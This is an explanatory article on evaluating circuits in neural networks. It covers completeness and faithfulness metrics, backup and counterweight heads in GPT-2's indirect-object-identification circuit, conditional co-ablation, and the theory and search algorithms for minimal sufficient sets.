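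The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. Wang and colleagues chose some subsets at random, used whole classes of heads, such as the three name-movers, for others, and built the rest with a greedy search. In the published version of the search, each step draws ten random heads from those left in the circuit and removes the one whose removal changes the circuit's logit difference most. They ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores.

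Random sets and whole classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.) These sets mixed heads with different roles, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacked. The worst score may be higher than 3.09, because only a sample of the possible sets was tested.

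The easier samples still helped to compare circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup name-movers and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while their own circuit's was off by 0.46, so the naive circuit was more faithful. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model kept performing well and the naive circuit did not.

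In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván object that this score mixes incompleteness with unfaithfulness. When K is empty, the score equals the faithfulness error, so an unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete whatever it contains. In one of their toy models, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit {A, +1} gives wrong answers because the −1 node is missing, so it fails the completeness test. Removing the +1 node makes it pass, although "incomplete" suggests that something should be added.

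### Removing the whole circuit

Because a small sample of sets may miss the bad ones, some later researchers replaced the whole family of tests with a single removal, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The researcher ablates the circuit from the full model and measures what the rest still does. On the same scale as the faithfulness ratio f, the removal score is

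r = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the metric and ∅ is the empty circuit. A score of 0 means that the behaviour has disappeared and 1 means that it has survived intact. Chen and colleagues instead measure how far the output moves from the original, so in their results a higher number is better.

The removal score tests whether the circuit is necessary as a set, not whether each component is necessary. In the OR gate, the score is 1 after removing A alone, because B still produces the answer. A researcher can always lower the score by adding components to the circuit, until it includes the entire model.

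Faithfulness and the removal score are the two extreme cases of Wang and colleagues' completeness test. When K is empty, their formula compares the circuit with the model. When K is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit with an empty circuit. A circuit can pass in both cases and still omit a backup component. Suppose a behaviour needs A together with either B₁ or B₂, and the proposed circuit is {A, B₁}. This circuit works alone, so f = 1. Removing it from the model leaves only B₂, which can't produce the behaviour without A, so r = 0. But if K = {B₁} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds with A and B₂.

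The IOI backups may well be arranged like this. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight attend and copy much as the name-movers do, so they may depend on the same earlier heads to direct their attention to the right name. If so, ablating a circuit that contains those earlier heads would disable the backups too, and the removal score would look good even if the circuit included none of the backups.

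### Accounting for the inputs in an attribution graph

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the other kind of completeness in 2025 for attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces how one prompt leads to one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the sparse features active on the prompt, and the output logits, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. Features never reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes for what they miss.

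*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for such a graph. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the logit more. Replacement is the share of paths from tokens to logits that run entirely through features.

Suppose a logit receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature receives half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The logit has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because it includes only paths that start from tokens, not from error nodes.

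*Turn-Averaged SAEs* calls both of these sufficiency metrics, but neither involves running the features alone, as the keep-only test does with a circuit. They don't test necessity either, since they don't involve removing anything from the model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, calculates completeness for a selected part of a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that only features the researcher has grouped count towards this score. Leaving a feature out of the groups lowers the score, but the model still ran with that feature active. A backup that is inactive on the prompt has no node in the graph, so the graph can have a perfect completeness score without it.

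### Adding faithfulness to the removal score

The faithfulness ratio and the removal score are more informative together than separately. They are the same ratio, f for the circuit alone and r for everything else alone, and the full model scores 1. If every component adds a fixed amount to the metric whatever else is working, the circuit's share and the rest's share must add up to the whole, and

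f + r = 1.

If f and r don't sum to 1, the circuit and the rest of the network interact. If f = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the sum is 1.4, so at least some of the behaviour is redundant because either side can supply it alone. If f = 0.3 and r = 0.2, half of the behaviour appears only when both sides are working, which is joint dependence. The OR gate with the circuit {A} gives a sum of 2, the highest possible without opposing components, and an AND gate with the same circuit gives 0.

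Chen and colleagues use a small network in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. If each gate contributes half of the behaviour, the scores are as follows.

| Circuit | Faithfulness f | Removal score r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 1 |

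They prove a general rule that explains the top two rows. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit includes every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits tends to drop backups. The smallest circuit with a perfect removal score includes every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate, so a search for small circuits with good removal scores tends to drop components that the remaining ones need to work.

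A sum far from 1 shows that contributions do not add, but the sum can also be 1 when they do not add. The circuit {A₁, A₃} contains only part of each gate, and its sum is 1 because the redundancy in one gate cancels the joint dependence in the other. The circuit {A, B₁} from the earlier example also has a sum of 1, although it leaves out a backup component.

The calculation also needs the same reference values in both tests and a metric on which contributions can add. Probabilities are a poor choice, as an example from *Sparse Transformer* shows. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability on its own, and setting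 those neurons to zero leaves 20%. The two fractions add up to 1.15, which looks like mild redundancy.

But contributions add in logits, and probabilities flatten out near 1. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the full model is at 3.89, the circuit alone at 2.60 and the model without the circuit at −1.41. If contributions to the log-odds add, the network with no active neurons (the empty circuit) must be at 2.60 − 1.41 − 3.89 = −2.70, a probability of about 6%. So if the empty circuit gave "eat" that probability, the excess of 0.15 would arise without any redundancy. Measuring logit differences from the empty circuit mostly removes this problem.

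### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

A high sum suggests that something outside the circuit can take over, but doesn't identify which component. To find the backup name-movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three primary name-movers, repeated their path patching, and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects among those not already in another group.

Gong and colleagues turn this into a general method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components. For every other component u, the researcher measures the effect of ablating u in the intact model, then measures it again with S already ablated. The score is

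score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S present.

The subtraction matters because some heads have a large effect both before and after the removal. Their effects have not grown, so their scores are near 0.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises all logits equally has a variance of 0 because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and ablating a head lowers only her logit, by 0.2 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the primaries have been removed. The two variances are 0.01 and 0.16, and the score is the difference, 0.15. Calculating the score doesn't require the right answer. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 284 forward passes per prompt.

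Measurements on only the intact model can miss a backup completely, as with the toy backup described earlier, whose output is q + (1 − q)b. Testing pairs can also miss one. Suppose two primaries and one backup can each produce the answer alone. Ablating the backup together with one primary does nothing, because the other primary still works, so the backup's effect appears only when both primaries are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect after S is removed equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S, whether they involve two components or more. A researcher can therefore get the whole sum by measuring the component's effect with S removed, without testing each combination separately.

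The method was tested by checking how highly it ranked Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| When effects are measured | Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model only | Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Intact model only | Best gradient-based estimate | 0.665 |
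| After removing the primaries only | Size of the ablation effect | 0.758 |
| After removing the primaries only | Gradient-based estimate | 0.767 |
| Both, then subtracting | Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The comparison with the intact-model methods is somewhat unfair. Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads by their effects after the primary heads were removed, which favors methods that have access to the same condition. But the methods in the third and fourth rows also have this advantage and do much worse, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. A gradient-based method that also subtracts reached 0.938.

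These eight heads become more important because of which heads are removed, and a large disturbance alone doesn't have this effect. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the behaviour and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, below chance. The effect isn't caused by LayerNorm either, since holding the normalisation factors at their clean values raised the score for removing the name-movers to 0.983.

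The heads that the method ranks highest also account for much of the repair. With the primary heads removed, holding the top eight at their original outputs lowered the IOI margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. So the method probably found heads that take part in the repair but are missing from the published list.

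### Does adding the backups complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues then added the selected heads to a circuit without backups, using their own version of completeness under removal. They compared how much the model and the circuit each lose when the primaries S are removed:

D = |[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|.

Because the formula compares losses instead of final scores, a constant gap between circuit and model cancels out. This answers part of Niels and Iván's objection that the score mixes in faithfulness. The last column of the table is a separate check. It uses KL divergence to compare the output with the primaries and added heads removed to the output with the primaries and documented backups removed.

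| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness D | Difference from removing the documented backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Eight documented backups | 0.30 | 0 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Eight with the largest effects after removal | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness and does slightly better than the published backups. Choosing heads simply by their effects after the removal gives a lower D, 0.18, but removing those heads changes the output quite differently from removing the documented backups. A single number such as D can be low because the effects of unrelated heads happen to add up to the right loss. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation also reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups only imperfectly. Measured by the IOI margin, the distance between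 the two effects was 0.99, not far below the 1.24 for random heads.

D also covers only one choice of K, the three name-movers. Wang and colleagues' worst scores came from mixed sets that no one would have thought to test, and a circuit with a low D may still fail on those sets. Conditional co-ablation also requires researchers to know already which primary set to remove.

Outside the documented case, the evidence is positive but weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to repair in twelve cases, including induction and the detection of repeated tokens. Their scores agreed with that measurement in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the induction heads they selected completed the circuit better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, the selected heads also did better than the model's next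 most important induction heads, a stronger comparison.

### Ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that the network recruits when its primary heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that some components, which they call counterweights, always respond to the primary component's signal and push in the opposite direction. Ablating the primary component removes that signal, so the counterweights push less and the behaviour partly recovers.

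To test this, they put every intervention on a single scale. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, on which the primary component (which they call the core) has activations a and a′, with midpoint m. Replacing the activation a with a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

The clean activation a has λ = 1, the other prompt's activation a′ has λ = −1, and their midpoint has λ = 0. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, the midpoint is 4 and zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the signal past the value for the opposite answer rather than just removing it. If a is 6 and a′ is 5, zero ablation has a dose of −11. The same ablation can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

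Mean ablation is gentler on average, but its dose also varies across prompt pairs. On IOI, Ahmad and colleagues found that the median dose was close to 0 for the two name-movers they studied, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one and 8% for the other.

They then varied the dose deliberately and measured how much a later component contributed to the answer. At each dose, they swapped that component's activation for its value on the partner prompt and recorded how far the margin fell. Their claim is that between −1 and 1 the contribution follows a straight line,

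E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at a neutral dose and γ is the component's sensitivity to the core. A counterweight has a negative γ, so it contributes more as the core's signal fades. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had chosen these components because their output weights raised or lowered words for truth and falsity, so the proportions do not describe the models as a whole.

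On IOI, they treated two of the three name-movers as the core and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven fit the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that normally lowers the correct name's logit, and the next steepest was −0.13. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the name-movers. Both of the heads that oppose the correct name weakened, and the one with the −0.89 slope began to raise that name's logit.

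The result is less clear for the documented backups. Four of the eight that Wang and colleagues list followed the line, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two had no measurable response, and the other two are in the same layer as the core, so they can't receive its signal. (Ahmad and colleagues also label head 11.6 as a backup, but it isn't on Wang and colleagues' list.) Most of the measured sensitivity on IOI is therefore in an opposing head rather than in the backups.

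### Backup or counterweight?

The two accounts overlap more than their names suggest, because a head with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. A head with own = 1.0 and γ = −0.9 contributes 0.1 when the core is intact and 1.0 at a neutral dose. Gong and colleagues would call it a backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. Even the toy backup in Gong and colleagues' proof contributes (1 − q)b, which is linear in q and so rises from the first step if q fades gradually from 1 to 0.

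A head that clearly works against the answer from the start is a different case. The table compares two invented networks that lose the same amount when a researcher removes the primary head.

| Contribution to the margin | Network with a backup | Network with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Primary head | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Responding head, with the primary present | 0 | −1.5 |
| Responding head, with the primary removed | +1.5 | 0 |
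| Independent head | 0 | +1.5 |
| Full model | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model without the primary | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the circuit is the primary head alone, both networks have f = 1 and r = 0.6. The sum of 1.6 suggests redundancy in both, but only the first network has a head that takes over when the primary is removed. In the second, the independent head was already contributing, and the counterweight cancelled its contribution. Freezing the responding head at its original output doesn't distinguish the networks either, because removing the primary then brings the margin to 0 in both.

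Ablating the responding head does distinguish the two networks. In the network with a backup, the ablation leaves the margin unchanged while the primary works, but lowers it from 1.5 to 0 once the primary is gone. In the network with a counterweight, it raises the margin from 2.5 to 4.0 while the primary works and has no effect once the primary is gone. Conditional co-ablation would therefore give the backup a positive score and the counterweight a negative one. It would still give a positive score to a head that switches from opposing weakly to supporting strongly.

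Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the IOI backups supply support of their own. With the three name-movers removed, the circuit still had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowered it to 0.81. Removing heads that had merely stopped opposing the answer would have made no difference. Self-repair on this task therefore seems to combine new support from some heads with weaker opposition from others.

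Whether the backups switch on is still disputed. A component with a threshold would keep its usual contribution until the core's signal had fallen far enough, while one with a standing response would change as soon as the signal began to fall. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. On the true-or-false task, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is evidence against an abrupt switch in most of the components. But they also report that a quadratic curve had about one sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend slightly.

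A curved response can arise without a threshold. One of the ten IOI heads had a clearly curved response, and Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to another head that passed on most of the core's signal. When they also held that head fixed, the response became nearly straight.

For the documented backups, a decisive experiment would reduce the signal of all three name-movers together, in small steps from the clean value. The IOI experiment left the third name-mover free to respond, and its first step halved the signal's strength. The outcome would change how researchers describe these heads, but not whether a complete circuit should include them, because removing the primary heads will reduce performance by a different amount in a circuit that omits a backup or a counterweight than in the full model.

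## Minimal sufficient sets and how to find them

The whole model is always a sufficient set and includes every backup component, but a researcher can't learn from it which components matter. Researchers therefore look for sufficient sets with as few components as possible. This aim conflicts with completeness, because a small circuit can be sufficient without including the backups.

### Four grades of minimality

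Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their definitions work with any yes-or-no test of sufficiency, such as whether a faithfulness score falls within a chosen tolerance.

| Grade | What it requires of a sufficient set |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component whose removal makes the set insufficient |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes the set insufficient |
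| Subset-minimal | No smaller set inside it is sufficient |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set anywhere in the network is sufficient |

Each grade is stricter than the one above it. The usual meaning of "minimal sufficient set" is subset-minimal.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a small network built from XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

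v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six values. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Removing a component sets its value to 0. A set of components is sufficient if, on its own, it still outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

The full set of six is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes the output to 0, but it is not locally minimal because removing v₆ does not change the output.

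The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one member makes the output wrong. Removing v₁ leaves x₁ XOR x₁, which is 0, and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₂ XOR x₁. But the set is not subset-minimal, because v₁ alone gives the right output.

The set {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because the two components together give x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and neither alone gives x₂. But {v₁} is also sufficient and has only one component, so it is cardinally minimal, meaning no sufficient set in the network is smaller.

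(Hadad and colleagues offer {v₁, …, v₅} as a set that is only quasi-minimal. In fact, removing any one of the five changes the output, so it is locally minimal too.)

Of the network's 64 possible sets of components, 16 are sufficient. All 16 are quasi-minimal, eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. The locally minimal sets contain between one and five components, so a circuit from which no single component can be removed may still be five times as large as necessary.

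### Are published circuits minimal?

Wang and colleagues used a different criterion for their IOI circuit. As Shi and colleagues describe it, a component v belongs in the circuit C if there is some set K of other components whose removal makes v important. If F is the average logit difference, this means that

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large for at least one K.

This criterion allows redundancy. In an OR gate, the circuit {A, B} passes, because removing B breaks the circuit once A is gone, and vice versa. By the definitions of Hadad and colleagues, {A, B} is not even quasi-minimal, since removing either component alone does no harm. Wang and colleagues needed a criterion that allows backup components because they also required their circuit to be complete. Their criterion excludes only components whose removal has little effect whichever set K is removed first, such as v₆ in the XOR network.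 Showing that a component fails the criterion can take a lot of computation, because there are about 34 million possible sets K for each head in the IOI circuit.

Shi and colleagues avoid this search by removing one edge at a time and testing whether the score changes more than it would if an irrelevant edge were removed. To estimate that baseline, they "inflate" the circuit by adding a random path with at least one new edge, then remove one of the new edges and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this many times. The new edges serve as irrelevant ones because a random path is unlikely to help with the task. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect than the baseline. They tighten the significance threshold to account for the number of edges tested.

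Of the four circuits from trained transformers, two passed and two failed. One that failed was the IOI circuit, from which Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges with little effect on faithfulness. The other was a circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and about half of its edges were removable.

A circuit can pass the test even if some of its edges matter little. A circuit for predicting argument names in descriptions of Python functions passed, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without harm. The irrelevant edges in that model had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect stood out.

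The test removes edges one at a time, so it can establish at most that a circuit is locally minimal. A circuit like {v₁, …, v₅} would pass. The test would also mark both inputs of an OR gate as unnecessary.

### Greedy deletion

The usual algorithm for finding a small circuit starts with the full model and goes through its components in a fixed order. It removes each one, tests whether the remaining set is still sufficient, and puts the component back if it isn't. One pass over n components takes n tests.

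A component that was needed early in the pass may become removable later, after other components have gone. To guarantee local minimality, the researcher repeats the pass until nothing more can be removed. In the worst case each pass removes only one component, and the number of tests is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

A binary search needs far fewer tests but gives a weaker guarantee. The researcher puts the components in order and tests whether the model works without the first half. If it does, the next test removes more components, and if it doesn't, the next test removes fewer. The search ends when it finds an m where the model works without the first m components but fails without the first m + 1. The remaining set is quasi-minimal, because removing component m + 1 makes it insufficient.

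The table gives the number of tests needed for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Each test runs the circuit on a whole set of prompts.

| Method | Number of tests | Guaranteed grade |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 8 | Quasi-minimal |
| Repeated greedy deletion | At most 10,440 | Locally minimal |
| Testing every set | 2¹⁴⁴ | Cardinally minimal |

On the XOR network, greedy deletion always ends at {v₁, …, v₅}, whatever the order. It can remove v₆, but after that, removing any one of the remaining elements changes the output. It never reaches {v₁}, because every path to it passes through a set that fails.

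Even n tests can be too many. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched for sufficient sets of neurons in computer models based on maps of the fly nervous system. On invented test problems with ten components, greedy deletion found the smallest set in all 21 cases. On a model of the whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, they limited each method to 1,200 tests. A version of greedy deletion that compares several candidates before each removal removed 75 neurons. A method that removes neurons in large bundles removed 157,577, but only under a loose tolerance that let the motor-response score fall by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

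If only a few neurons matter, splitting bundles is faster still. The researcher removes a large bundle and, if the behaviour fails, splits it and tests each part. A part with no needed neurons can be removed after a single test. In a walking model with 4,604 neurons, five of seven such searches reached a sufficient set of 148 neurons in 66 to 97 tests. The other two got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons.

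### Monotonicity

A single pass of greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set if sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

To see why, suppose greedy deletion returns a set C, and some smaller set C′ inside C is also sufficient. Then C contains a component c that is not in C′. The algorithm kept c because, when it tested c, the components remaining without it were insufficient. But those components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were sufficient, which is a contradiction.

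The OR and AND gates are monotone. The XOR network is not, because {v₁} is sufficient and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues also prove that monotonicity can fail in a simpler network that more closely resembles a language model. In this network, for an input x between 0 and 1, two components each add x to the output and a third subtracts x, so the total is x.

| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
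| All three | x |
| Both positive components | 2x |
| One positive and the negative | 0 |
| One positive | x |

Greedy deletion stops immediately because removing any single component changes the output. Either positive component is sufficient alone, but to find this smaller set the researcher has to remove the other positive component and the negative one together.

In a trained model, a search may also keep a head that supports the right answer and a head that suppresses it, even though the circuit would match the model with both removed. Removing only the suppressing head makes the circuit too confident, and removing only the supporting head makes it not confident enough. When Shi and colleagues removed more and more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others. They connect this with the heads that lower the correct name's logit.

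Sufficiency still isn't monotone when the test requires only a minimum margin instead of a close match, because adding a suppressing head can push a sufficient circuit below the minimum. It is monotone under either test if each component can only raise the margin, whichever other components are active, because adding components then always brings the circuit closer to the full model from below.

Hadad and colleagues instead change the test, requiring the circuit to match the model for every combination of values that the removed components could take over a range of inputs, rather than for one reference value. Once added to the circuit, a component no longer varies freely but takes the value it computes. If that value was already one of the possibilities, the larger circuit is tested on only some of the smaller one's cases, so it must pass if the smaller one did.

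The proof assumes that any values the components can take separately can also occur together. Taken literally, this assumption can't hold across the layers of an ordinary deep network, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. A researcher could satisfy it by letting every removed component vary independently over a wide enough range, but many of the resulting combinations would never occur in the model, and perhaps only large circuits would remain sufficient under all of them.

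### Blocking sets

Sufficient sets have a counterpart in blocking sets, whose removal leaves no sufficient set among the remaining components. The relationship is easiest to see in a network with three components and the output

y = A AND (B OR D).

| Components working | Output y | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 1 | None |
| A, B | 1 | D |
| A, D | 1 | B |
| B, D | 0 | A |
| A | 0 | B, D |
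| B | 0 | A, D |
| D | 0 | A, B |
| None | 0 | A, B, D |

The rows with y = 1 show that the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, D}. The rows with y = 0 show that the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B, D}.

The network needs A and at least one of B and D to produce the output. No component is sufficient alone, and only A is necessary, because B and D can replace each other. A researcher who tested each component separately for sufficiency and necessity would therefore conclude that A matters and find no evidence that B or D does.

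Each minimal sufficient set overlaps with each minimal blocking set, as the table of shared components shows.

| | {A} | {B, D} |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | B |
| {A, D} | A | D |

Every sufficient set must share at least one element with every blocking set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the blocking set would not block anything.

The converse also holds when sufficiency is monotone. If a set H is not sufficient, then by monotonicity no set inside H is sufficient either. Removing everything outside H therefore leaves no sufficient set, so everything outside H is a blocking set that H doesn't overlap with. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it overlaps with every blocking set, and the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that does so. By the same argument, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that overlaps with every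 sufficient set.

In a monotone network, a set blocks the behaviour exactly when it is necessary, because if the full remainder fails, so does every subset of it. Without monotonicity, a set can be necessary without blocking the behaviour. Removing v₂ from the XOR network changes the output, so v₂ is necessary, but it doesn't block the behaviour because {v₁} remains and is sufficient.

Hadad and colleagues use this duality to search for the smallest circuit. They remove single components from the full model, then pairs, then triples, and record the removals that break the model. After each round, a standard solver finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from every recorded removal. If this set is sufficient, it is the smallest circuit.

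In the example, the first round finds only {A}, so the solver proposes A alone, which fails. The second round adds {B, D}, and the solver proposes {A, B} or {A, D}, either of which works. In a monotone network, no sufficient set can be smaller than the solver's proposal, even if the proposal fails, because every sufficient set must overlap with each blocking set found so far. If a researcher has a circuit of 12 components and the solver proposes a set of 11, the circuit is at most one component larger than the smallest sufficient set.

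The method saves work when the network has small blocking sets. A network with 31 components has 4,991 sets of up to three components, compared with about 2.1 billion sets of any size. But a small language model with 46,080 components has about 16 trillion sets of three alone.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, even for a four-layer network and a single input. If a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm could always find this set, it could also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

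The proof converts a known hard problem into a circuit. The problem is to find k people who are all friends with one another, given a list of people and their friendships. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and one output neuron. The input neuron activates every person neuron. A friendship neuron activates only if the neurons for both friends do, and the output neuron activates only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons do.

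Let k be 3, and suppose there are at least three friendships, so that the full network outputs 1. A circuit that also outputs 1 needs the input, the output, at least three friendship neurons, and the neurons for everyone in those friendships. It needs only three person neurons if those three people are all friends with one another. A sufficient circuit of eight neurons therefore exists exactly when the list contains three mutual friends. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would also find groups of k mutual friends quickly, for any k.

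The search is still hard in general if we look only for small circuits, because the friendship problem is hard even when k is small compared with the number of people. The search is harder still if the circuit must match the model on every possible input, since even checking a proposed circuit may then require trying every input.

These results concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to search than one built to encode a puzzle. Redundancy can help because it gives a search more sufficient sets to find, but it also means the search will find one of several possible explanations.

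### Minimal for which test?

A circuit can also be small because the test was easy to pass. Hadad and colleagues showed this by running greedy deletion on small image networks with two tests. The first compares the circuit's output with the model's on sampled images. The second is stricter and uses a verifier, a program that proves the two outputs stay within a tolerance for every image in a small neighbourhood around the samples. They then checked how often circuits found with the first test passed the second.

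| Dataset and number of components | Size of circuits found from samples | Share that pass verification | Size of verified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects), 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft position), 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The verified circuits are guaranteed to pass, because the algorithm puts a component back whenever the verifier can't confirm that the circuit works without it. Their size is more informative. On MNIST, they needed only about three more neurons than the circuits found from samples to match the model throughout the neighbourhood. So the circuits found from samples were missing components that mattered on images only slightly different from those in the test.

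The bigger drawback of verification was its running time. In a network of 31 neurons, finding an MNIST circuit took about 0.3 seconds using samples and about ten minutes using the verifier. Verification isn't yet practical for large language models.

Hadad and colleagues compared reference values in the same way. On MNIST, 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with means still matched the model when the removed neurons took other values from a continuous range. The verified circuits were also smaller here, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for means. Although the verified test is stricter, it may have given smaller circuits because greedy deletion stopped early in the tests with a single reference value, which need not be monotone.

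In a separate experiment on 50 digits, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits found by greedy deletion were the same size as the lower bound from the blocking sets, so no smaller circuit was possible in those cases.

### Eight components out of 46,080

In language models, researchers have to use heuristic searches. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) searched for the components needed to reproduce one prediction at a time. The main model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but was trained separately. Its components are 36,864 MLP neurons and 9,216 attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 numbers a head produces at each position.

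Oskin applies the keep-only test just at the position where the model makes its prediction, using zero as the reference value. Earlier positions run normally. A set is sufficient if the model's most probable next token stays the same.

The search begins with components that contribute strongly to the predicted token. If they aren't sufficient, it finds the component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level and adds the earlier components that feed into it. It repeats this step until the model predicts the token again. It then removes components until removing any one more would make the set insufficient, so the result is locally minimal.

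Oskin started with 150 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. On 12% of them, the model produced the right token even with no components kept, so those predictions were no test of sufficiency. The search succeeded on 115 of the others, and the median set had eight components, less than 0.02% of the total. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time.

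Comparing eight components with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would be misleading, because Oskin's components are much smaller and the test requires only the top token to match, not the margin or the other probabilities. Each set also explains only one prediction. When Oskin kept the same components in a context with a different right answer, the model gave neither the old nor the new answer 89% of the time. A circuit for a whole task must work on many prompts, and the components it needs may vary from prompt to prompt.

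The sets' small size doesn't seem to depend on replacing the removed components with zeros. In another search, Oskin replaced them with a linear approximation of what each layer normally adds, and the median set size was 18 components, compared with 16 for zeros. That search used a different procedure and sample, so neither figure is comparable with eight. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets had between two and sixteen components.

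All these sizes are upper bounds, because the search might have stopped at a locally minimal set that contains a much smaller sufficient set, as happens in the XOR network.

### Different searches find different sets

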